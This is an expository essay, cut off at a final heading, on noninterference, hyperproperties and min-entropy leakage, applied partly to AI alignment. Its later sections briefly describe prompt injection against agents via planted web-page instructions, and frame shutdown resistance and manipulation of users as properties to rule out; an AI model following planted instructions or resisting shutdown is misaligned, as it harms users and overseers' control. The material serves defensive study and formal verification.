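# Noninterference, hyperproperties and quantitative information flow as models for alignment properties

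## Noninterference: comparing two runs of a system

Noninterference requires that nothing one party does or enters in a computer system affects what another party sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* for systems whose users hold different security clearances. It remains the reference definition in information-flow security, which studies how a system's inputs influence its outputs. Later definitions relax the requirement. Some measure how much influence there is, and differential privacy limits the influence of any one person's data.

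People want similar guarantees from AI systems. Operators want to be able to switch a system off regardless of what it was trying to do, and users want advice that does not steer their decisions towards someone else's goals. Both guarantees involve comparing what happens with what would have happened if one thing had been different, and noninterference is the standard way to make this comparison precise.

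Controlling access to files does not stop a program from leaking data it is allowed to read. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program downloaded to a home computer. The program needs the owner's financial records, so the owner can't block access to them, and it has a legitimate reason to send billing data to its vendor. The owner wants to know whether the billing message depends in any way on the financial records.

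We need three terms to state that question precisely. An *execution*, or trace, is one complete run of a system, recorded as a sequence of states or of inputs and outputs. The *high input* is the input that must not affect what a particular party, the *low observer*, sees. The terms come from classification levels, where high means secret. In the tax example, the financial records are the high input and the vendor is the low observer. All other input is low input, which the observer is allowed to know.

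### Deleting the high commands

The machine in Goguen and Meseguer's definition has users, states, commands and outputs. One function determines the next state from the current state, the user and the command that user issues. Another determines the output each user sees in each state. The machine is deterministic, so the same commands in the same order always lead to the same state.

Now take any sequence *w* of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and strike out every command that came from a high user. This operation is the *purge*. If Ann is high and Bob is low, and the sequence runs "Ann writes, Bob reads, Ann deletes, Bob reads", the purge leaves "Bob reads, Bob reads". The high users do not interfere with the low ones if, for every sequence *w* and every low user *u*,

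view(*w*, *u*) = view(purge(*w*), *u*),

where view(*w*, *u*) is what *u* sees once the machine has processed *w*. Bob's screen must look as it would if Ann had never touched the keyboard.

The requirement is strict. Goguen and Meseguer apply it to the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If those commands do not interfere with a user, and F did not exist at the start, then the system will keep reporting to that user that F does not exist, even after someone else creates it. The requirement also applies in only one direction. Bob's commands may still change what Ann sees, so a system can let information travel up through the clearance levels but never down.

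*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates the definition in cleaner notation and describes it as an experiment. The observer issues one command, reads the result, and tries to infer whether the machine has processed the full history or the purged one. The machine is secure if the observer can never tell the two apart in this way. Rushby also explains that noninterference improved on earlier models because it specifies the required result and allows any mechanism that achieves it. The earlier models specified a mechanism for granting and refusing access, and one could build systems that met their literal requirements but were plainly insecure.

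Most later work uses a two-run form, which requires two executions with the same low inputs to have the same low outputs, even if their high inputs differ. For the machines above, this is equivalent to the purge condition. Suppose the purge condition holds, and let *w* and *w′* contain the same low commands in the same order. Purging either one leaves the same sequence, so the observer's view is the same after *w*, after the purged sequence, and after *w′*. Conversely, suppose the two-run form holds. The purged sequence, in which the high user is silent, is itself a possible input with the same low commands as *w*, so the observer's view is the same after both.

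The two-run form suits programs that read their input at the start and write their output at the end, where there are no commands to delete. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, write it in one line. Let a program *f* take a high and a low input and return a high and a low output. Then *f* is noninterfering if, for all high inputs *a* and *a′*,

*f*(*a*, *b*) = (*c*, *d*) implies *f*(*a′*, *b*) = (*c′*, *d*).

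The high output may move from *c* to *c′*. The low output *d* has to stay where it is.

### Three one-line programs

Let *h* be a high input, *l* a low input and *o* the output that the low observer reads, each a single bit. Xor gives 1 when its two bits differ and 0 when they match. Here is *o* under three programs, for every combination of inputs.

| *l* | *h* | o := l | o := l xor h | if h then o := 1 else o := 0 |
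|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To check noninterference, we compare rows that share a value of *l*. The program "o := l" produces the same output for both rows in each pair, so it is secure.

Under "o := l xor h", the output changes with *h* in both pairs. This is a direct, or explicit, flow because the high value appears in the expression that the program assigns to the low output. An observer who knows *l* can recover *h* by computing *o* xor *l*. Someone who knew neither bit and thought both values of *l* equally likely would learn nothing about *h* from *o*, and a form of encryption relies on this. The program still violates noninterference, because the definition holds *l* fixed and so treats it as known to the observer.

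The program with the "if" assigns only the constants 0 and 1 and never copies *h*, but *o* always ends up equal to *h*. This is an indirect, or implicit, flow, in which the secret affects the output by determining which instruction runs.

Indirect flows are hard to catch with a tool that watches a program as it runs. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) discusses a program that sets a public variable to 1 if the secret is 1 and otherwise does nothing. When the secret is 0, a monitor that inspects assignments finds none, yet the variable's unchanged value reveals the secret. A monitor can guard against this by treating everything after the branch as secret, but then secrecy labels can only become stricter, and the tool soon marks nearly every result as too sensitive to release. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep. Analysing the program text in advance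 avoids some of these problems because the analysis also covers the branch that a given run does not take.

### Why one run settles nothing

In the first row of the table, with both inputs at 0, all three programs output 0. Anyone who has only the record of that run cannot tell the secure program from the two insecure ones.

In general, a single run of a deterministic program, described by its high input, low input and low output, cannot show whether the program is secure. A secure program could produce the same run if it gives that output for that low input whatever the high input is. An insecure program could also produce it, but give a different output for the same low input when the high input changes.

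*Expressing Information Flow Properties* (Kozyri, Chong and Myers, 2022) gives the example of Alice, a social network user who does not want her coworkers to learn which groups she belongs to. She joins "Broccoli Fans", and her coworkers start to see advertisements for broccoli. If they would have seen the same advertisements anyway, nothing has leaked. The evidence of a leak is therefore a pair of executions, the actual one and another in which Alice does not join the group and the advertisements do not appear. The course text *Noninterference*, which includes machine-checked proofs, tries to define secrecy by relating inputs to outputs within one execution and calls the attempt "a complete failure".

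Many familiar requirements are easier to check than noninterference. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single run that breaks this rule is enough to show that the system violates it. The paper calls such a rule a trace property, and it calls a requirement on the whole set of a system's executions, such as noninterference, a hyperproperty. The difference matters to an auditor because a log records only what the system did, while showing interference takes two runs, one of which may never have taken place.

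A correlation between secret and public values does not show that the secret influences the public value. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean describes a system that copies every value into a secret audit file before writing it to a public one. The secret entry predicts the public value perfectly but does not influence it, since both come from the same low user's command. McLean concludes that a breach requires causal as well as statistical dependence. Comparing two runs handles this case because it changes the high input itself and checks whether the public output changes.

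### What the definition leaves open

Noninterference protects only high inputs. McLean points to programs that turn a public seed into a secret cryptographic key. If such a system also had a channel that sent every key to the low observer, it would still satisfy the 1982 definition, because it has no high input to protect. The definition also assumes that the system is deterministic, which is false for any system that makes random choices. The usual fix is to compare the probabilities of the low outputs rather than the outputs themselves.

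Whether a program satisfies noninterference also depends on what the observer is assumed to see. A program that loops forever when the secret is nonzero, and stops otherwise, reveals whether the secret is zero to anyone who can notice whether it has stopped. Smith gives a less obvious example, a program whose code appears to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. On one server it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because the two branches used the processor's cache differently. Most definitions used for program analysis assume the observer can't see running time, so this program satisfies them. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude more generally that a system protects information only relative to a model of what attackers can observe.

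### Untrusted input and trusted output

So far the high input has been a secret, but it can also be untrusted data. Sabelfeld and Myers credit this observation to Biba, who worked it out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Confidentiality restricts where information may go, and integrity restricts where it may come from. Li and colleagues show that the formula stays the same if "secret" is relabeled as "tainted" and "public" as "untainted". It then requires that tainted input not affect untainted output. Their example is an encryption program whose random numbers an adversary must not be able to influence.

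Most uses of these ideas in AI alignment take the integrity direction, because the worry is usually that an AI system, or text that reaches it, will affect decisions that belong to someone else. The clearest cases so far concern agents, which are programs that use a language model to read documents and operate tools on a user's behalf. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page in the hope that an agent will follow them. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, adapts noninterference to this setting. It treats the system policy and the user's request as trusted, and retrieved documents, browser text and tool outputs as untrusted. The test varies the untrusted text and checks whether a protected feature of the agent's output stays the same. This is hard to guarantee because the model receives both kinds of text joined together and computes each next word from all of it.

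Noninterference can be proved for the software around the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and gives a machine-checked proof of a probabilistic form of noninterference, which covers either confidentiality or integrity. Practical tools tend to attach labels to data, which leads to label creep. *SPA* (2026) describes a system called FIDES that keeps one label for everything its planning model has read so far, so a single untrusted page can cause the whole context to be labeled untrusted.

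Strict integrity is also too restrictive for an agent, which has to read an email to answer it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore requires that the agent's decision depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data, and not change when an adversary alters the rest. That is a sensible aim, but most of the difficulty then lies in deciding what is relevant. Another approach is endorsement, a deliberate step that promotes untrusted data to trusted after some check, such as verifying a digital signature. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, the user performs the check and must confirm the exact value before untrusted content can drive a sensitive action. But the paper acknowledges that what the agent displays can steer what the user types next. Because the system treats the user's typing as trusted, untrusted content can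 still influence the agent through the user.

Integrity in this sense has a weakness that confidentiality lacks. As Sabelfeld and Myers note, a system can corrupt its own data by computing incorrectly, without any outside interaction. A program that always returns the same wrong answer satisfies noninterference. So would an AI system that pursued bad aims of its own, if untrusted text had no influence on it.

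### Assigning the roles

According to Kozyri and colleagues, writing an information-flow property means choosing which entities to consider and under what conditions information may pass between them. Applying the definition to a new subject requires the same two choices, and they are the main modelling decision. The table gives a rough first assignment. A principal is a party whose instructions an AI system should follow, such as its developer, operator or user.

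| Property | What varies | Who observes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One person's data | An outsider who reads the output | The output |
| Respect for shutdown | The AI system's aims and earlier actions | The principals at the off switch | That a stop command stops the system |
| Non-manipulation | The result the AI system is after, with the facts held fixed | The person it advises | That person's decision |

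One plausible-looking assignment, with the stop command as the high input and the system's behaviour as the low output, gives the wrong requirement. Noninterference would then require the system to behave identically whether or not anyone had pressed the button, so only a system that ignores the button would satisfy it. The actual goal is corrigibility, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes as a system's remaining open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. This requires the system's behaviour to depend on the command, and the command to have the same effect whatever the system's preferences are. The last column of the shutdown row should also exclude the principals' decision to press the button, since they ought to be free to react to what the system has done.

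## Hyperproperties: which comparisons a finite test can refute

A tester can show that a deterministic program violates noninterference by producing two runs. For some closely related requirements, no finite number of runs can show a violation, even when one exists. Clarkson and Schneider worked out which requirements a finite set of runs can refute. The distinction matters to anyone who evaluates an AI system by running it many times and reading the results.

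### Sets of runs and sets of systems

The theory models a system as the set *T* of its possible executions. Each execution is an infinite sequence of states, and one that stops is treated as repeating its final state forever. A trace property *P* is a set of acceptable executions. A system satisfies *P* if all its executions are in *P* (*T* ⊆ *P*), so a checker can examine each execution separately.

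A hyperproperty *H* is a set of sets of executions. Since a system is itself a set of executions, *H* can be read as the set of acceptable systems, and a system *T* satisfies *H* if *T* ∈ *H*. Every trace property *P* has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all systems whose executions all lie in *P*.

Mean response time is an example from outside security. A service contract may require that the mean delay between request and response, taken over all executions, be at most one second. Whether a run with a ten-second delay is acceptable then depends on how quick the other runs are. A limit on the mean within each execution would be an ordinary trace property. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the engineering example of a code that must tolerate a noisy channel. Any two different messages must have code words that differ in at least *d* places, which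 is a requirement on pairs of runs of the encoder.

Clarkson and Schneider write the main secrecy definitions in the same form. Let low(*t*) be the sequence of low inputs and outputs in execution *t*, and high(*t*) the sequence of its high inputs. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference becomes

∀*t* ∈ *T* ∃*t′* ∈ *T*: high(*t′*) is empty and low(*t′*) = low(*t*),

together with the condition that *T* is a deterministic machine. In words, for every run there is a run without any high input that looks the same to the low observer. This is the purge condition again.

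Other definitions also cover systems that are not deterministic, for instance because several processes take turns in an unpredictable order. One of them is *observational determinism*:

∀*t*, *t′* ∈ *T*: if *t* and *t′* look alike to the low observer in their first state, they look alike throughout.

The system may behave unpredictably out of sight, but to the low observer it has to appear deterministic. *Generalized noninterference* is more permissive:

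∀*t₁*, *t₂* ∈ *T* ∃*t₃* ∈ *T*: high(*t₃*) = high(*t₁*) and low(*t₃*) = low(*t₂*).

For any two runs, there must be a third that has the high inputs of the first and looks exactly like the second to the low observer. Whatever the observer sees is then compatible with every sequence of high inputs that the system can receive.

Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, illustrate the difference with a model of a conference management system. The low observer is a reviewer, who may know the reviews and decisions for assigned papers and nothing about the rest. If the editor always follows a paper's most favourable review, two runs with the same reviews end in the same decision, so the model satisfies the two-run form of noninterference. If the editor can instead pick freely among the paper's reviews, two runs with the same reviews can end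 in "accept" and "major revision". The model then fails the two-run requirement, although the editor has consulted nothing secret, but it still satisfies generalized noninterference. It violates generalized noninterference if the editor may copy the decision from a review of any paper in the system, because the secret reviews then affect which decisions are possible.

### Violations that two runs can show

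For single executions, computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which forbid something bad, from liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. Any violation of a safety property, such as a forbidden network write after a file read, shows up within a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

Clarkson and Schneider carry the distinction over to sets of runs. They imagine a tester who starts the system, watches it for a while, resets it and starts again. At any moment the tester holds a finite set *M* of finite, partial runs, called an observation. It can grow in two ways, since the partial runs may continue and new runs may join them. Write *M* ≤ *T* if every partial run in *M* is the beginning of some run of *T*. A hyperproperty *H* is *hypersafety* if

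for every *T* ∉ *H* there is an observation *M* ≤ *T* such that every *T′* with *M* ≤ *T′* is also outside *H*.

In words, every system that violates the requirement can produce some finite evidence of the violation, and any other system that could produce the same evidence also violates the requirement.

Observational determinism is a hypersafety property, and a finite pair of runs can show that a system violates it. In *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah give an example of such a pair for a closely related policy. Both runs receive the same low input for three steps, but one outputs on, on, on and the other outputs on, on, off. The tester can stop there, because extending the runs or adding more would not remove the conflict.

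A hyperproperty is *k*-safety if evidence of a violation never needs more than *k* runs. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety, and observational determinism is 2-safety. For an example with larger *k*, suppose a system splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and each run may output one share. Requiring that the system never output all *k* shares across its runs is then *k*-safety. If the requirement covers splittings into any number of shares, it is still hypersafety, but no fixed *k* is large enough for every violation. For a fixed *k*, a checker can run *k* copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the combined system.

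A hyperproperty is *hyperliveness* if every observation can be extended to a system that satisfies it, so a tester never has conclusive evidence of a violation. The limit on mean response time is an example. However slow the observed runs are, the system might also have a run with enough quick responses to bring the mean below one second.

Many requirements combine hypersafety and hyperliveness. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property. Their example is a medical records system that must keep records confidential, in the sense of observational determinism, and must eventually notify patients whenever someone opens their file. Finite tests can expose a breach of confidentiality, but they can never expose a failure to eventually notify a patient.

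A single requirement can also have one part that a finite test can refute and another that it can't. For example, a strict form of noninterference forbids a program from revealing the secret through its output or through whether it stops. Two runs that start with the same low inputs and finish with different low outputs refute this requirement. If one run has finished and the other is still going, the test hasn't refuted it, because the second run may still stop with the same low output.

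### When a third run has to exist

Generalized noninterference is hyperliveness. If a tester has recorded two runs but not the third run that the definition requires, the record doesn't show whether the system can't produce that run or just hasn't produced it yet. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that adding the missing run for each offending pair always repairs a violating set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every *possibilistic* secrecy definition, meaning one that depends on which runs are possible and not on how probable they are, is also hyperliveness.

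Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, trace this to a general limit on testing through a system's interface. A test samples behaviours, and the sample may be incomplete, so the test can show that a behaviour exists but not that one is absent. They conclude that tests can refute only prohibitions, which are requirements that a system cannot start violating by losing behaviours.

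One of their examples is a simple anonymity requirement. At least two different inputs must be able to produce each output, so that nobody can work out the input from the output. Suppose the first test shows that input 0 produces output 0. The sample fails the requirement. In the second test, input 1 also produces 0, so the sample passes. It fails again when input 2 produces 1, then passes when input 3 also produces 1. Because each new test can change whether the sample passes, the result doesn't show whether the system meets the requirement.

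Knowing how the system works can remove this obstacle. The 1982 definition also contains a "there exists", but two runs can refute it because the machine is deterministic. If the tester removes the high commands and Bob's screen changes, rerunning the remaining commands will never produce the original screen. Clarkson and Schneider therefore classify the definition as hypersafety among deterministic machines, but not among systems in general. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a large class of "for every run there is another" requirements, no monitor that only observes runs can ever reach a verdict. The paper's monitor also analyses the program's code, which can establish that a run is impossible, but it may return no answer when the analysis is too imprecise.

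An evaluator has neither kind of help with a language model that picks its words at random. The matching run might come on the next try, and nobody can yet determine from the model's weights that it never will. Repeated tries still provide statistical evidence. If a thousand independent tries fail to produce the matching run, its probability is almost certainly below one percent. But generalized noninterference can hold even if that run occurs only once in a billion tries, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

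That tolerance seems to me a fault in the definition more than in the testing.

A rare exception does little to protect a secret that nearly always determines the output. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) introduces a logic that replaces "for all" and "there exists" with measures of the total probability of the relevant runs.

### Removing behaviours can break secrecy

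Programmers often begin with a specification that leaves some choices open and settle them later. The later version *refines* the earlier one if its executions are a subset of the original ones. Refinement never breaks a trace property, because if all the original executions were acceptable, all those in the subset are too.

Refinement does not always preserve secrecy. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*. One refinement of this system always outputs *h*.

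| *h* | Output | System that outputs 0, 1 or *h* | Refinement that always outputs *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | possible | possible |

The original system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, since both outputs are possible for either value of *h*. The refinement keeps only the first and last rows, so its output reveals the secret. It also violates generalized noninterference, because combining *h* = 0 from the first row with output 1 from the last requires the second row, which the refinement removed.

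Refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if a system satisfies the requirement, so does every system with only some of its runs. All hypersafety properties are subset-closed, because removing runs cannot create evidence of a violation. So are all trace properties, including some that no finite test can refute, such as the rule that every request eventually gets a response. The limit on mean response time is not subset-closed, because removing the quick runs can raise the mean above the limit.

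Observational determinism therefore survives refinement, but it does so by being strict from the start. It rejects the original system in the table, where two runs with *h* = 0 can have different outputs, and it would reject the editor who picks freely among a paper's reviews. Whether this strictness is worthwhile depends on who makes the open choices. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, discuss the same three-way choice and note that it might be acceptable if both outputs are equally likely. But an adversary who can influence the choice could use it to extract the secret.

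Refinement can also happen without an adversary. Suppose an evaluator tests a language model that samples its words at random, and the operator then deploys it set to always pick the most probable word. The deployed system refines the tested one, because every answer it gives was already possible during testing. A guarantee modelled on observational determinism would still hold, but one modelled on generalized noninterference might not.

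*On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) studies a stricter notion of refinement, due to Attiya and Enea, that preserves all hyperproperties even if an adversary controls the scheduler, the component that decides which process runs next. The usual proof method matches each step of the new system with steps of the old one. The paper finds that this is not enough when the scheduler has to keep giving waiting processes their turn, and adds a condition that guarantees progress. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) finds that a compiler may drop behaviours if only subset-closed hyperproperties have to be preserved.

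### Writing the comparison in HyperLTL

To check such requirements by machine, one needs a formal language for them. Linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, describes a single run with operators such as G, "at every step", and F, "at some step". Clarkson and colleagues extended it to HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀) and "there exists a run" (∃) and lets a formula refer to several runs at once. Let *l*(π), *h*(π) and *o*(π) be the low input, high input and output on run π, each a single bit, and read ↔ as "has the same value as". In Finkbeiner's survey, observational determinism is

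∀π. ∀π′. (*l*(π) ↔ *l*(π′)) → G (*o*(π) ↔ *o*(π′)).

For all pairs of runs, if the low inputs agree at the start, the outputs agree at every step. Generalized noninterference is

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ((*h*(π″) ↔ *h*(π)) ∧ (*l*(π″) ↔ *l*(π′)) ∧ (*o*(π″) ↔ *o*(π′))).

For every pair of runs there is a third that, at every step, has the same high input as the first and the same low input and output as the second.

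Exceptions to noninterference are easy to add. A login screen has to reveal whether a password is correct, which plain noninterference forbids. Clarkson and colleagues add a premise to the first formula, so that two runs need to look alike only if the passwords entered are both right or both wrong. The new formula still quantifies over all pairs of runs and is still hypersafety. Non-manipulation needs a similar premise, because an adviser's output ought to change when the facts do.

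The step from "for all" to "there exists" makes requirements harder to check by computation as well as by testing. For a system with finitely many states, Finkbeiner reports that checking a formula with only one kind of quantifier takes memory that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. One change of quantifier raises this to a polynomial, and each further change adds an exponential. In *OmegaHyper*, Pacheco (2026) tested a new checker on 120 published problems, nearly all with at most one change of quantifier, and it left seven undecided. Deciding whether a requirement is consistent, meaning that at least one set of runs satisfies it, is harder still. Algorithms can decide this for formulas that use only "for all", but no algorithm can decide it for every "for all, there exists" formula.

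According to Finkbeiner, HyperLTL cannot express that there is a common deadline by which some event has happened on every run. This limitation matters for shutdown, where one may want to guarantee that the system halts within some fixed time without specifying that time in advance. HyperLTL can easily express a specific deadline, such as ten steps.

These results are about finite-state models. For ordinary programs, researchers use program logics, which are rules for deriving what code guarantees. Most of them handle only particular patterns of quantifiers. In *Hyper Separation Logic*, Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026) present the first logic that allows any pattern for programs that allocate and modify memory as they run, and they verified its rules with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They use it to prove generalized noninterference for a small program. The logic can also express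 a violation of this property, meaning that two runs exist for which every candidate third run fails. Proving a violation shows that no suitable third run exists, which testing through the interface cannot show. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) finds relatively few machine-checked treatments of hyperproperties, despite their importance in security.

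## Min-entropy leakage: measuring how much gets through

Noninterference forbids a login screen from revealing whether a password is correct unless an exception is made, and that exception treats a password with three possible values the same as one with a billion. A wrong guess rules out a third of the possibilities in the first case and almost none in the second. *Quantitative information flow* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how much the observer learns. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) write in *Differential Privacy* that researchers turned to such measures because a complete absence of leakage is too strong a goal in practice. Such a measure also suits advice from an AI system, because the advice would be useless if it had no influence on the person who asked for it.

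### Programs as channels

The theory describes a program as a *channel*, a table with one row for each value of the secret and one column for each output. Each entry is the probability of that output given that secret, so every row adds up to 1. A small example comes from *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider. A program compares a stored password with the guess a user types, and the only possible passwords are A, B and C. The guess is a low input, so each guess has its own channel. If the user types A, the channel is:

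| Password | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The theory assumes that the observer knows this table and has some idea of which passwords are likely before seeing any output. These initial probabilities are the *prior*, π. The *prior vulnerability* is the chance of guessing the secret in one try from the prior alone, which is the probability of the likeliest secret:

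*V*(π) = max over *x* of π(*x*).

After seeing an output, the observer guesses whichever secret is now most likely. The *posterior vulnerability* is the chance that this guess is right, averaged over the outputs:

*V*(π, *C*) = Σ over *y* of (max over *x* of π(*x*) *C*(*x*, *y*)),

where *C*(*x*, *y*) is the entry for secret *x* and output *y*. The *min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the posterior vulnerability divided by the prior vulnerability. One bit of leakage means that the output doubles the chance of a correct guess. The name comes from min-entropy, −log₂ *V*(π), which is the measure of uncertainty that the leak reduces.

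If the three passwords are equally likely, the prior vulnerability of the checker is 1/3. The program accepts with probability 1/3, and the observer then knows the password. It rejects with probability 2/3, and the observer then has to choose between B and C. The posterior vulnerability is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the leakage is one bit. An observer who is already fairly sure of the password has less to gain:

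| Prior on A, B, C | Prior vulnerability | Posterior vulnerability | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.58 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

A checker with a million equally likely passwords also leaks one bit, because testing one password raises the chance of identifying the right one from one in a million to two in a million. Subtracting the vulnerabilities instead of dividing them gives *additive leakage*, which is 1/3 for three passwords and one millionth for a million. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) defines both versions.

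The *capacity* of a channel is the largest leakage that any prior can produce. No π(*x*) is larger than *V*(π), so replacing π(*x*) with *V*(π) in the formula for posterior vulnerability can only raise the total:

*V*(π, *C*) ≤ *V*(π) × Σ over *y* of (max over *x* of *C*(*x*, *y*)).

The leakage is therefore at most log₂ of the sum of the column maxima. The uniform prior reaches this limit, because every π(*x*) then equals *V*(π), so the capacity is log₂ of that sum. The checker's column maxima are both 1, so its capacity is log₂ 2, or one bit. In a deterministic program every possible output has a column maximum of 1, so the capacity is log₂ of the number of possible outputs.

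A capacity of zero means the column maxima add up to 1. Each row adds up to 1 too, and no entry exceeds its column's maximum, so every entry must equal that maximum and all the rows are identical. The outputs then have the same probabilities whatever the secret is, which is the probabilistic form of noninterference.

Zero leakage for one prior is a weaker condition than zero capacity. Suppose a program reports a secret bit correctly three times in four, and the observer already thinks the bit is 0 with probability 0.9. The observer's best guess is still 0 whichever value the program reports, so the leakage is zero, although the capacity is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

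### Smith's case against Shannon entropy

Early work measured leaks with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Shannon entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the secret's possible values, and it corresponds to the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the secret using the best strategy. The leak is how much the entropy drops when the observer sees the output. Geoffrey Smith argued against this measure in a 2009 paper, which Aarhus University's course slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce at length.

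Smith compares two programs whose secret *h* is a number of 8*k* bits, with all values equally likely. The first outputs *h* if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The second outputs the last *k* + 1 bits of *h*. For *k* = 8, which makes *h* a 64-bit number, Smith's formulas give:

| | Outputs *h* if it is a multiple of 8, else 1 | Outputs the last 9 bits of *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
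| Remaining Shannon entropy | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of guessing *h* from the output | just over 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The second program leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure, but the first reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time. In the other cases, the first program's output leaves the observer with nearly 64 bits of uncertainty, so the average is almost 56 bits. Each extra bit of uncertainty halves the chance of a correct guess, so this average can look safe while being a poor guide to the observer's average chance of success.

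Fano's inequality, the classic way to turn Shannon entropy into a guarantee about guessing, can give a weak bound. For a program that outputs the last 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, it guarantees only that a guess will fail with probability at least 0.81, while the true probability is 0.9999999925. Smith notes that the inequality cannot be strengthened much in general, because it is nearly exact for the first program in the table.

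The same problem affects current designs for language models. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system with a ledger that limits how much its exchanges with a cloud model can reveal about a user's private context. One version of the limit applies to Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, like Shannon entropy, averages logarithms of probabilities. If an observer starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret, a budget of 4 guarantees only that the chance stays below 0.34. If the same budget applied to the logarithm of the ratio between the final and initial chances, which is what min-entropy leakage measures, the chance could rise by a factor of at most *e*⁴, to about 55 in a million.

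### Observers who want something else

Min-entropy leakage assumes that the observer has one guess and must get the secret exactly right. Smith adds a third program, which reveals all but the last 3 bits of *h*. It leaks 61 bits, about as much as the first program, but an observer with eight guesses will always find the secret. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first program may be more dangerous, because its output shows the observer when it is safe to guess.

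To cover such cases, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a *gain function* *g*(*w*, *x*), which gives the observer's benefit from action *w* when the secret is *x*. The *g*-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best action:

*V_g*(π) = max over *w* of (Σ over *x* of π(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*)).

The posterior version again averages over the outputs, and *g*-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior version to the prior one. A gain of 1 for the right guess and 0 for any other gives ordinary vulnerability. Other gain functions reward a guess that is close to the secret, a guess about part of it, or success within several tries.

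Another of Smith's examples, an election, shows how much leakage depends on the observer's goal. Six voters choose independently between two candidates, each with probability 1/2, and the system publishes one candidate's total. The chance of guessing all six votes rises from 1/64 to 7/64, so the leakage is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. An observer who only wants to know one particular voter's vote starts with a 1/2 chance of guessing it. Betting that this voter sided with the majority raises the chance to 21/32, so the *g*-leakage is 0.39 bits.

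Nobody can list every goal an observer might have, but capacity provides a limit that covers a very large class of them. A result known as the Miracle Theorem states that *g*-leakage never exceeds capacity, for any prior and any non-negative gain function. The proof resembles the one for capacity. The posterior *g*-vulnerability is

Σ over *y* of (max over *w* of (Σ over *x* of π(*x*) *C*(*x*, *y*) *g*(*w*, *x*))).

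Replacing each *C*(*x*, *y*) with its column's maximum cannot lower the total, because no gain is negative, and the new total is *V_g*(π) multiplied by the sum of the column maxima. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) uses the theorem to compare training methods that add noise to protect the training data, and ranks methods with smaller capacity as safer against reconstruction.

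The theorem can fail when gains are negative. Suppose a right guess gains 1, a wrong guess loses 1 because of the alarm, and staying silent gains 0. Before any output, silence is the best choice and the expected gain is 0. After the first of Smith's programs has run, the expected gain is 1/8, since the observer guesses only when certain. The ratio of 1/8 to 0 is infinite, so no finite capacity can bound it. Additive leakage is still usable and equals 1/8. With the third program, silence is still the best choice after seeing the output, so the expected gain stays at 0.

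Gain functions are also general enough that researchers are unlikely to need a different framework for each new threat. In their 2019 axiomatization, Alvim and colleagues prove that gain functions can express every non-negative vulnerability measure that is continuous and convex in the prior. Convexity means that an observer who knows which of two distributions produced the secret does at least as well, on average, as one who doesn't.

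### Rare disclosures

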